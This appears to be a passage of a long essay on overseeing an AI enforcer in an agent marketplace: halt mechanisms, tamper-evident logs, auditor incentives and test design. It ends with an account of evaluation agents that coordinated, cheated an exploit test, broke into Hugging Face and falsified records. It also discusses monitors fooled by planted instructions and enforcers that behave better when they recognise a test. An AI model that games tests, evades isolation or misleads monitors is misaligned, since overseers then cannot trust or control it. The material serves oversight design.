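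The research on training is better designed. De-escalation training teaches officers to slow an encounter down, keep their distance and talk. Most earlier evaluations of it were weak, and many came from nursing and psychiatry. The criminologist Robin Engel led a study of a course that police in Louisville, Kentucky, introduced in 2019 (Engel, Corsaro and colleagues, 2020, *Examining the Impact of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training*). According to CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training*, officers trained in groups of 40 to 50, seated with colleagues from their own division and often a supervisor. Divisions still waiting for the course served as the comparison.

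NCJA, an American criminal justice association, reports that after de-escalation training, force incidents fell by 28.1 per cent, injuries to citizens by 26.3 per cent and injuries to officers by 36 per cent. These falls were larger than the changes in arrests over the same period, so fewer arrests alone don't explain them. Training could also change which incidents officers record, but the fall in injuries makes this a less likely explanation, because an injury is harder to leave out of the record. Engel and colleagues call the study the first known to demonstrate significant changes in officers' behaviour as a direct result of de-escalation training. They also advise combining the training with supervision, so the result doesn't justify an operator relying on good instructions alone.

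Restrictions transfer to AI enforcers better than reporting rules or training. An operator can build an enforcer that has no means of removing an agent, while a police chief can only forbid officers to shoot. Reporting rules may work on officers partly because reports take time and invite questions from a superior. The time and the questions don't deter a model that can write a thousand reports in a minute, though they may still make the staff who approve sanctions more careful. Training is the least certain to transfer. The operator could tell the enforcer to prefer the mildest adequate sanction, but would have to run staged cases to see whether this changed its choices.

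*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes one way to write the restrictions into software. A policy card is a file of rules that both people and programs can read. Each rule allows an action, denies it or requires escalation. An exception needs a named approver, a reason and an expiry date. Mavračić designed the cards for agents in fields such as finance and healthcare, but an operator could write one for its enforcer. The marketplace's card might allow the warnings and one-day suspensions in its mandate, require escalation for anything longer, and deny the removal of agents. Because each version has a number and a program can compare two versions line by line, an outsider could see if the operator raised the one-day limit to a week.

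A program that validates the card can check that an exception has a named approver, but not that the approver considered the exception. Platforms have filled compulsory fields with the word for "empty", and an operator could fill the approver field with the name of an employee who approves everything.

### Who may order a halt

A halt often has to take effect before anyone can hold a hearing. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes how the company halts its own research jobs, such as training runs and tests, and says it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to stop or pause a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. The monitor or another system sends the job's identity number to the Control Room system. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still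 has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that stores recent permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay.

Control Room also fails closed, meaning that every job that depends on it stops if it breaks down or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, and stays stopped until the service returns. A model therefore can't escape a halt by disabling Control Room. This design suits research, where stopping everything mostly causes delay. In a marketplace, a crash would stop every honest seller's agent, so anyone who wanted to hurt all the sellers would only need to crash the enforcer. The marketplace could compromise by blocking dangerous actions, such as moving customers' money, while the enforcer is down and letting agents continue with ordinary ones.

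OpenAI's monitoring software can raise an alert or pause a job directly, depending on the severity of what it finds. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that a job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This is a good trigger for an automatic halt because whether a connection exists is a question of fact. An automatic halt for collusion between sellers needs a human decision soon afterwards, because identifying collusion takes judgement.

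People can order halts too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a system that pages the safety, security and research teams after an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The burden of proof thus falls on whoever wants to continue. The C ÷ (C + H) rule supports this if a breach would be much worse than a delay. If a pause cost $100,000 and a breach $10 million, a 1 per cent probability of a breach would be enough to justify pausing.

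This procedure is much slower than Control Room. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring surfacing a concern, and the teams then had another 30 minutes. A halt ordered this way could take an hour, with Control Room taking up at most 35 seconds of it. A monitor that pauses a job itself avoids most of that hour, but it acts before anyone has looked for an innocent explanation.

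The three teams also have different interests. A pause delays the research team's work, while the safety team would get much of the blame for a breach. OpenAI did not explain in August which team decides if they disagree. Pausing a job should be easier than resuming it, so any one of the three teams should be able to pause a job, and the research team should not be able to resume it alone.

Someone outside the teams should then review what happened. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group of senior staff makes recommendations about the safeguards on models before release, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. This chain would be far too slow to order a halt, but it could review halts afterwards, along with alerts that the teams dismissed. Dismissed alerts matter just as much, because a wrongly dismissed one leaves a dangerous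 job running. Everyone in the chain belongs to the company, which may be acceptable for OpenAI's own jobs, where a wrongful halt mostly harms OpenAI, but is not enough for a marketplace that halts other firms' agents.

The marketplace could let its monitor or any duty engineer order a halt of up to an hour. Like the circuit breaker's hold, the halt would end automatically unless someone outside the enforcement team extended it. Each month, the outside reviewer would receive a record of every halt and extension. The order would also need the credential that the mandate requires, since a forged order would be an effective way to shut down a rival.

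Lifting a halt can take longer than ordering one. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused frontier models on research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then examined the jobs one at a time. Some resumed under new controls, but many involving its Astra model were still paused in August. The marketplace might also have to review agents one at a time if a flaw affected thousands of them, so it should decide in advance which to restore first. Priority should go to the sellers losing the most money and those posing the least risk.

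### What body cameras changed

*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock, 2019) found that cameras had no statistically significant effect on recorded uses of force or on complaints. The trial, the largest early test of body cameras, studied 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, and assigned cameras to about half of them at random. Many people had expected cameras to reduce police use of force because officers would know that somebody could watch the footage.

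Cameras may still work despite this result. Officers without cameras often worked beside officers who had them, so both groups may have behaved as if someone was recording. Cameras could also have led officers to report force they would otherwise have left out, which would hide a real fall in its use. Washington's police had already gone through years of federally supervised reform of their use of force, so they may have had less room to improve than other departments.

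Later reviews reached somewhat different results. A 2020 systematic review of 30 studies by Cynthia Lum and colleagues found no consistent effect on officers' use of force. Complaints fell, though perhaps only because people had become less willing to complain. The review also suggested that cameras may reduce force more where officers have less freedom to switch them off. In 2021 researchers working with the University of Chicago Crime Lab combined trial results and estimated that cameras cut complaints by about 17 per cent and force by about 10 per cent. The average effect is probably small and depends on who controls the camera and whether anyone watches the footage.

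An operator shouldn't expect even this much from recording an enforcer, because a camera works, if it does, by making an officer worry about being caught, and a model has no career to lose. A log is useful for finding and correcting mistakes, but the operator has to assign someone to do this. The enforcer should have no way to turn the recording off.

### Bias that enforcement records hide

Even complete footage of every police stop would leave out the people officers saw and chose not to stop. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) show that this gap can make biased policing look fair. If officers discriminate in choosing whom to investigate, estimates of discrimination based on their records will be biased. Many of the quantities researchers want can't be worked out from such records, even for the people who were stopped.

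Suppose the marketplace has 1,000 sessions by small sellers' agents and 1,000 by large sellers' agents, and the agents behave identically. In each group, 100 sessions look seriously suspicious and 400 look slightly suspicious. The enforcer investigates the serious cases in both groups, but the slight ones only for small sellers. It is also harsher on small sellers once it investigates.

| | Small sellers | Large sellers |
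|---|---|---|
| Serious cases investigated | 100 | 100 |
| Suspended for these | 60 | 40 |
| Slight cases investigated | 400 | 0 |
| Suspended for these | 40 | 0 |
| Suspended, as a share of cases investigated | 20% | 40% |
| Suspended, as a share of all sessions | 10% | 4% |

Small sellers are two and a half times as likely as large ones to be suspended for the same conduct. But if the enforcer records only its investigations, the operator can truthfully report that it suspends large sellers twice as often as small ones once it investigates them. This report is misleading because needless investigations of small sellers rarely end in suspension, which lowers their rate of suspension per investigation.

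Comparing only the serious cases would reveal some of the bias, with 60 suspensions against 40. But this comparison requires records of how serious each case was, and the enforcer writes those records. An enforcer biased against small sellers may also describe their conduct as more serious.

Knox and colleagues developed a method for calculating how large the discrimination could be, but it requires an outside estimate of how biased the original stops were. In their study of police use of force, they reported using 0.32 for stops of Black civilians, meaning that about a third of those stops would not have happened if the person had been white. The equivalent figure for the small sellers is 0.8, because 400 of the 500 investigations would not have happened if the seller had been large. Knox and colleagues later issued a correction that revisited the table of estimates based on this input,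 but it doesn't affect the argument that the missing cases matter.

Police researchers can seldom recover those missing cases, because officers don't write down everyone they see. An AI enforcer reads nearly every session, so its operator can also record the sessions where it takes no action, with almost no extra work.

### What an enforcer must log

The contents of the log follow from what a reviewer will need to find out.

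| What a reviewer needs to find out | What the log must contain |
|---|---|
| Whether a decision was right | Everything the enforcer read, its score, the rule and the outcome |
| Whether a milder sanction would have worked | Sanctions already tried, questions sent and the seller's replies |
| Who was responsible | Versions of the model, its instructions and the threshold, and the name of any approver |
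| Whether a sanction stayed within its limits | When it took effect, when it ended and who extended it |
| Whether the enforcer targets some sellers | A score for every session it read, flagged or not |
| Whether it spares some sellers | Flags that the enforcer or staff dropped, and sessions it didn't read or refused to label |

The log should include the enforcer's stated reason, but that reason may not be what caused the decision. The exact inputs and versions are more useful, because a reviewer can use them to rerun the real case under a different seller's name, as the operator can with staged cases. The reviewer should run the case many times under each name, since a model can give different answers to the same input. The operator must also keep old versions of the model working, which it might otherwise have no reason to do.

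Recording unflagged sessions needn't take much space. At a million sessions a month, entries of 1,000 characters each add up to about a gigabyte a month. Whole transcripts take far more space and contain customers' messages, so the operator should keep them only for flagged sessions and a random sample of the rest. At the high threshold, a sample of 10,000 unflagged sessions would contain about 20 missed violations. The enforcer must not choose the sample, because it could leave out its worst mistakes.

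The log also has to be kept for longer than any dispute it might be needed to settle. Mavračić's validator rejects a policy card if the records expire before the next scheduled review, but it would accept one-day retention if reviews were daily. In the marketplace, sellers have six months to appeal, so the operator should keep the evidence for at least six months, and longer if an appeal is still open.

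### Making later edits visible

The operator controls the log and could change it after a complaint. A chain of hashes makes such changes visible. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code. The same record always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a sound function, nobody can feasibly find another record that has the same code. In a chain, the program calculates each entry's code from the entry together with the code before it:

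code of entry n = hash of (entry n + code of entry n − 1)

Suppose entry 11873 records that the monitor gave HK-2 a suspicion score of 71. In May, Harbour Kitchenware complains, and an employee changes the score to 95. The entry no longer matches its code. If the employee recalculates the code, the new code won't match the one the program used for entry 11874, so the employee would have to recalculate the code for every later entry too.

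An employee could recalculate the whole chain, and the new version would be internally consistent. The operator therefore has to regularly give outsiders the latest code. It could send it to the outside reviewer every hour and print it on each suspension notice, so that sellers hold copies too. Anyone with a code from before May could then show that the log had changed. An employee could still rewrite entries made since the last code went out, so the interval should be short. Outsiders should also compare their codes, because the operator could otherwise keep two logs and show them to different people.

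The chain can't expose an entry that was false from the start. If the enforcer had recorded a score of 95 when the monitor gave 71, the chain would preserve the false score. The Hugging Face incident also involved falsified records. An operator can have the monitor, the system that imposes sanctions and the seller's agent each keep a separate log, so that a false entry in one will probably conflict with the others. No policed agent should be able to write to the enforcer's log, and the enforcer should be able to add entries but not alter them.

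The chain also does not reveal an event that nobody recorded. A suspended seller can prove an omission by producing a notice that has no matching log entry. But the enforcer sends no notice for a session it ignores, so an operator could leave a favoured seller's sessions out of the log without anyone complaining. To catch this, the outside reviewer could ask randomly chosen sellers for their own lists of sessions and check that every session is in the log.

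## Auditing the enforcer without an endless chain of auditors

The marketplace's outside reviewer holds the log's codes, samples the enforcer's decisions and reads the record of every halt. But the reviewer could be careless, or reluctant to upset the operator that pays it. If the operator hires a second reviewer to check the first, the same doubts apply to the second, and to every reviewer added after that. This is the regress behind Juvenal's question about who guards the guards.

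### Hurwicz's ways out

In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) contrasts Juvenal, who posed the title's question, with Plato, whose character Glaucon thinks it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz observes that societies enforce many rules reasonably well, so something must stop the endless chain of guardians, and he suggests several things that could.

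One way to avoid an endless chain of auditors is to use a physical device that needs no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves a car park by the wrong exit. Similarly, a marketplace of AI agents can be built so that its enforcer has no technical means of removing an agent. Such limits reduce the damage an enforcer can do, but they don't make its judgements correct.

Another way to end the chain is to have an honest person with enough power or standing to restrain the others. Hurwicz calls such people intervenors and thinks they exist but are rare. One intervenor near the top can be enough, provided that those who appoint someone to the post can recognise one.

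Elections can hold enforcers accountable even without intervenors. Suppose inspectors take bribes and their supervisors let them. If the supervisors are elected, voters who find out can remove them, so the voters act as the top level of guards. Nobody elects a marketplace operator, and a small seller can't easily punish it by leaving, so the closest equivalent is a regulator that answers to a legislature.

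Ambition can also motivate officials to police enforcers. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members passed a share of their bribes to their supervisors, who in turn passed a share to their own. Higher judicial officials set up a sting and had the corrupt members arrested. These officials didn't face election, but the sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

Hurwicz's last suggestion is a circle of three guards. The first protects some treasure, the second checks on the first, the third checks on the second, and the first checks on the third. No fourth guard is needed if these checks keep all three honest. That is a large assumption, because the three can agree to overlook one another's failings.

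### Why bribes can defeat a chain

*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) makes this objection to the circle and proves that collusion can defeat an ordinary chain too. In its model, a monitor can pay to investigate a suspect or skip the work. If the monitor reports an offence, it earns a reward and the suspect pays a fine. The suspect can instead bribe the monitor to keep quiet. A second monitor investigates whether the first made its accusation without evidence, a third investigates the second, and so on.

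To prevent bribes, a monitor's reward for reporting an offence must be at least as large as the fine the suspect would avoid. Otherwise, the monitor and the suspect both gain from a bribe. But a large reward also gives the monitor an incentive to invent accusations. The fine for a false accusation must be larger than that reward, because the next monitor, which checks the first, will miss some false accusations. That larger fine then sets the minimum reward for the next monitor.

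Suppose a colluding seller faces a fine of $1,000, and each monitor investigates every case and detects half of all false accusations. The first monitor's reward must be at least $1,000, so its fine for a false accusation must be at least $2,000. The second monitor's reward must then be at least $2,000 and its fine at least $4,000. The tenth monitor's reward must be at least $512,000. The growth rate depends on how the monitors behave, but Strulovici proves that the amounts must grow without limit. If they can't, no monitor in the chain investigates honestly.

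The proof assumes that monitors care only about their own payoffs and that each can always strike a deal with the next. Strulovici concludes that institutions need some people who behave ethically, which makes Hurwicz's intervenors necessary. He also notes that several monitors at each level could make bribery harder, though they would then have to agree on a finding.

### Staging violations to test the auditor

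*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) starts with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check every night that the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. Rahman proposes that Ann sometimes secretly take money from the till. On nights when she has taken some, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will get him paid.

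The marketplace could pay an auditor in this way to re-examine sessions that the enforcer cleared. Suppose checking a session properly costs the auditor $10 worth of effort, and one session in 20 contains a planted violation. The operator pays $10.53 for correctly calling a session clean, $200 for finding a planted violation and nothing for a wrong answer. An auditor that doesn't check earns an average of $10 per session, whether it calls every session clean or reports a violation every time. An auditor that checks earns an average of $20, or $10 after subtracting its effort. Slightly higher payments would make checking the best choice. If only one session in 1,000 contained a planted violation, the payment for finding one would have to rise to $10,000.

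Rahman points out that similar tests are common. American airport security officials try to smuggle weapons past their own screeners and superimpose images of bombs on the X-ray screens. Police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers hand them in.

Under Ann's deal, if a waiter steals $50 on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage for reporting it honestly. This flaw matters more in a marketplace, where real violations occur, than in Rahman's model, where employees follow instructions once the incentives are right. An auditor should therefore be paid only for sessions where the right answer is already known. Some of these sessions should be known to be clean, and the auditor must not be able to tell the known-answer sessions from the rest.

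Rahman acknowledges that his contracts are vulnerable to collusion, since anyone who knows about a staged violation can warn the monitor. The employee who plants violations in the marketplace should therefore have no dealings with the auditor.

Rahman describes a version of the scheme with two workers and a monitor in which all the payments and penalties add up to zero. The person running the scheme gains nothing by lying about the results, so nobody has to monitor that person. A marketplace operator could gain by lying, because a bad audit damages its reputation. Someone else should therefore plant the violations and score the answers.

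### Monitors who answer to the people they watch

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that people share, some of which have lasted for centuries. In her chapter in Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she reports that most of the self-organised systems chose their own monitors, who answered to the users. In some systems the users took turns as monitors, and in others they all paid into a fund for the monitors' wages.

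The users also watched the monitors. Rosano reproduces an extract from Ostrom's earlier book *Governing the Commons* in which farmers who share water in rotation monitor one another without extra effort, because each wants a full turn. If one check fails, the others remain. The chain of monitors ends with the users, who lose their water or fish if the monitoring fails.

The evidence for this is broad but not very precise. Ostrom cites a study of 130 forests in a dozen countries, in which local people with a right to harvest were more likely to monitor one another. Forests were in better condition where they did, though this may be partly because people take more trouble to monitor a forest that is already healthy. Michael Cox coded 33 papers that assessed Ostrom's eight principles for lasting institutions, and 24 of them moderately or strongly supported the principles. Accountable monitoring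 is only one of the eight, so this count is only weak evidence of its separate effect.

Everyone who uses a fishery loses if it collapses, but sellers who collude gain at the shoppers' expense. If sellers alone chose the marketplace's auditor, some would prefer one that overlooked collusion. Shoppers or their representatives should therefore help choose the auditor. Sellers would be better judges of how well the enforcer applies rules that protect them from one another, such as a ban on placing fake orders with a rival.

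### What still works on a model

Several of these solutions influence people through pay, promotion or fear of dismissal. Nobody has shown that these incentives affect the behavior of a model trained to flag violations.

| Solution | Why it works on people | What it can do for an AI enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | They make the violation impossible | The same |
| Intervenors | Conscience | Training may produce similar conduct, but the operator has to test for it |
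| Elections | Fear of losing office | Put pressure on whoever regulates the operator |
| Stings | Hope of promotion, fear of arrest | Expose corrupt staff |
| A circle of guards | Fear of being reported | Little, especially if the guards are copies of one model |
| Staged violations | Pay for correct answers | Measure the model, and motivate the vendor that gets the pay |
| Monitors chosen by users | Fear of dismissal and loss of standing | Let users replace a bad model |

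Replacing a model works even if the threat of replacement doesn't change its behavior. For example, replacing a monitor that misses collusion with one that catches it stops the misses. But unlike firing an employee, which also warns other employees, replacing one model does nothing to improve the rest.

A model with no use for money can't be bribed with it, so Strulovici's proof doesn't apply directly to a chain of models. But a planted instruction can have the same effect as a bribe and costs almost nothing. The proof still applies to the companies that build, run and audit the models, because they respond to money.

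### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to file environmental audits every year since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution in its air and water. Auditors often charged less than the measurements cost to take, which suggests that some never took them.

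Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system on 473 factories. About half of the factories, chosen at random, used the new system for two years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor and paid the auditor from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, covered the cost of an audit. Engineering colleges then re-measured a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, fees ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, and auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more.

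Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of the factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

The new rules cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories that hadn't chosen them than at those that had. The improvement therefore can't have come only from better auditors joining the new system.

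Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, and it was clear for water but not for air. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so these had the most to gain from cleaning up. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group also made the average effect larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

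Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so the trial can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the central pool and the re-checks. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but this comparison wasn't randomised. The researchers expected the parts to depend on one another. For example, if factories could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract business, even with re-checks.

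The chain in Gujarat removed most false reports with only two levels of checking, although Strulovici's proof might lead an operator to expect very little from a short chain with modest rewards. Colleges did the final check. They never audited these factories as clients, so they had no business to lose by reporting honestly. To end the regress in practice, an operator may only need someone at the top who has little to gain from a false answer.

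### Who should choose and pay the enforcer's auditor

A marketplace operator that chooses, pays and can dismiss its own auditor has recreated the old Gujarat system. A regulator could instead keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each marketplace at random, and pay them fixed fees from a pool that all marketplaces fund. A university department that does no work for marketplaces could re-check a fifth of each auditor's cases.

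The choice of auditor matters just as much when the auditor is an AI system. An operator could privately run ten audits, with different models or samples, and publish the most flattering. Suppose 1 per cent of the enforcer's decisions are wrong and each audit examines 300 at random. A single audit has about a 5 per cent chance of finding no errors, but the chance that at least one of ten audits finds none is about 40 per cent. The auditor should therefore register its model, instructions and sampling method with the regulator before it starts, and report every run.

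Audit results also need consequences. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories at least once, so a bad report was a credible threat. If nobody can fine an operator or suspend its enforcer, honest audits may change very little.

### How many cases to test

The auditor could follow this plan every quarter to measure how often the enforcer fails. Outside investigators would look into the causes of any serious failure.

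| What the auditor measures | Cases | What a good result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Share of upheld suspensions that are wrong | 300 chosen at random | With no errors, the rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence |
| Recall for each major rule | 385 planted violations | If the enforcer catches 90%, its recall is probably between 87 and 93% |
| Whether a second enforcer helps | The same planted violations | The two enforcers rarely miss the same ones |
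| The auditor's own accuracy | 60 of the 300 suspensions, re-checked by someone else | The re-checker finds no errors that the auditor missed |

If 1 per cent of upheld suspensions were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. An auditor that finds no errors in such a sample can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit when no errors are found is 3 divided by the number of cases. With one error in the sample of 300, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent, and with three errors to about 2.6 per cent.

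The auditor has to draw these cases from the right group, so the plan tests wrongful suspensions and missed violations separately. If the auditor drew them from all of the marketplace's million monthly sessions, an enforcer that never flagged anything would be right 99.5 per cent of the time, because only one session in 200 contains a violation. That enforcer would have a 22 per cent chance of getting through an audit of 300 sessions without an error. The plan uses suspensions that a person has already upheld because about a quarter of the flags are wrong at the high threshold, so a sample of unreviewed suspensions would include many errors.

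The auditor can also make mistakes. If it noticed only half of the wrongful suspensions it examined, finding none in 300 cases would show only that the rate of wrongful suspensions was below about 2 per cent. The re-checks limit this problem. If the auditor had wrongly approved 5 per cent of its cases, re-checking 60 of them would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one mistake. At half an hour per case, the main sample would take one reviewer about a month, and the re-checks about another week.

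Random samples are an inefficient way to measure recall when violations are rare, so the auditor plants violations and counts how many the enforcer catches. The number it needs is:

cases = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) ÷ margin²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. For a recall near 90 per cent, a margin of three percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0009, or about 385 cases, and a margin of one point requires about 3,460. If the recall were nearer 60 per cent, a three-point margin would require about 1,025.

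These numbers apply to one kind of violation at a time. Suppose 335 of the 385 planted cases are obvious and the enforcer catches them all, while the other 50 are subtle and it catches 10. Its recall is about 90 per cent overall but only 20 per cent on subtle violations. An operator that wants to know how well the enforcer catches slow, silent collusion has to plant enough cases of it. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of violation that somebody thought to plant.

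### When the enforcer recognises the test

Planted cases give a misleading result if the enforcer can tell them from real ones and treats them differently. Suppose it recognises three quarters of the planted violations and flags all of those, but catches only 60 per cent of the violations it takes to be real. Its measured recall is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6, or 90 per cent, while its recall on real violations is 60 per cent. Planting more cases makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

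An enforcer can do better on a test than in the marketplace without intending any deception. Staged sessions may involve sellers with no history, unusually round prices or conversations that end as soon as the violation is complete, and the enforcer may have learned to associate such details with violations. It may also have seen published test cases in training.

The auditor can make planted cases harder to recognise by starting with a real session and changing only what is needed to make it a violation. It should spread the cases over the quarter and tell nobody on the enforcement team which ones are planted. As in Gujarat, it can announce how many cases it will check without saying which or when.

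The auditor should then test whether the planted sessions pass as real. It could ask another model to sort a mix of 200 planted and 200 real sessions. If the model gets far more than half right, the planted sessions are recognisable. A score of about half is encouraging but not conclusive, because the enforcer might notice something that the other model missed. The auditor should also compare the enforcer's recall on planted violations with its recall on violations found in other ways, such as through other agents' reports. Much higher recall on the planted violations could mean that the enforcer recognises the tests, or that the planted violations are easier to detect.

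### When a second enforcer helps

An operator might add a second enforcer to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 10 per cent of violations and their errors are independent, they both miss only 1 per cent. If they make identical errors, they both miss 10 per cent, and the second adds nothing. For two enforcers with the same miss rate m, the general formula is:

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

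Here r is the correlation between the two enforcers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. A correlation of 0.2 raises the share of violations that both miss from 1 to 2.8 per cent. Both enforcers would then miss 140 of the marketplace's 5,000 monthly violations, compared with 50 if their misses were independent and 500 if they were identical.

The planted cases can show which of these is closest to the truth. In 385 violations, two independent enforcers would both miss about 4, and two identical ones would both miss 38 or 39. The auditor should choose the cases before it knows how either enforcer handles them. If it planted only violations it knew the first enforcer would catch, it would never see the two fail together.

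*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) argues that the number of monitors matters less than which ones the same trick can fool. Three models that read the same document give little more protection than one, because a single forged invoice or planted instruction may mislead them all. The marketplace could have one enforcer read the agents' conversations and another read only prices and suppliers' invoices, so that an instruction hidden in a conversation would never reach the second enforcer.

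Using different evidence doesn't solve every problem. The same paper finds that cheap models refuse correct payments whichever source they read, so the auditor has to measure shared false alarms as well as shared misses. The enforcer itself is the least useful source of a second opinion, because self-attribution bias can make a model judge its earlier decisions too leniently.

### Making several agents responsible for every harm

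Even good enforcers can be arranged so that none of them could have prevented a particular mistake. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, August 2026) proposes a formal way to avoid this in procedures where agents make decisions one after another. An agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented any harm, whatever the others did. A procedure has peer k-oversight if every harmful outcome it can reach has at least k responsible agents.

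Suppose the marketplace has two enforcers, A and B, and the harm is the removal of an innocent seller's agent. A decides first, and either can remove the agent alone. If A removes it, neither enforcer is responsible under this definition. B never got to decide, and A could not have guaranteed the agent's safety by clearing it, because B might still have removed it. If removal needs both enforcers to agree, each could have prevented the mistake by refusing, so the procedure has 2-oversight.

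Requiring both enforcers to agree works less well against the opposite mistake, leaving a guilty agent in the marketplace. If A wrongly clears the agent, neither enforcer is responsible, because A could not have guaranteed the agent's removal while B was free to refuse. The operator could let a named person overrule the enforcers and order a removal, but this would end the protection against wrongful removal, because A and B could no longer guarantee that an innocent agent would stay.

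The operator therefore has to decide, for each sanction, which mistake is worse. It should require both enforcers to agree before a permanent removal. Either enforcer should be able to act alone to briefly halt an agent that is stealing card details, so that both are responsible if the theft continues. Mohsen and Naumov suggest that future work could similarly require a higher k for more serious harms.

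The first of their two results is that if some way of dividing the decisions among agents gives k-oversight, then so does some way of dividing them among just k agents. In their example, AI agents decide which of three lakes each of six factories dumps waste in, and the fish in a lake die if four factories dump waste in it. Three agents that control two factories each can provide 2-oversight, but so can two agents that control three each.

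The proof gives every point in the procedure a number, which is zero where harm has occurred and at least k at the start. Each step lowers the number by at most one, and at every point before harm occurs, at least one available step doesn't lower it. One agent makes all the decisions at points numbered 1, another makes those at points numbered 2, and so on up to k. Harm can occur only if the number falls from k to zero, and each of the k agents could have prevented this by choosing a step that didn't lower the number.

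The second result is an algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists. Its running time is polynomial, so it grows manageably with the size of the procedure. An operator could therefore map its enforcement steps and check them before switching the enforcer on.

The definition depends only on what an agent could have done. An enforcer that approves a removal because of a forged invoice counts as responsible because it could have refused, even if it couldn't have known the invoice was forged. The definition also doesn't account for how likely the agents are to fail together. Mohsen and Naumov say that 2-oversight protects against one rogue agent, and that protection against k colluding agents requires (k + 1)-oversight. Two copies of one model count as two agents in the mathematics, but a single planted instruction could make both approve the same wrongful removal. An operator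 should check in the planted cases that two enforcers seldom fail together before counting them separately.

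## Investigating serious failures and deciding who answers for them

An audit can measure how often an operator's enforcer fails. After a serious failure, somebody has to find out what happened, why nothing stopped it and who should pay for the damage. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let outsiders try to do some of this after its agents attacked another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact through an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on the model-sharing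 site Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had an impossible task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited in the way the instructions require. Agents with such a task looked for ways to cheat, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI apparently ran no such check. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

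The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first misconduct to discover that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days at its offices, in three visits ending on 16 August. METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

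The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misconduct. OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded similar message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

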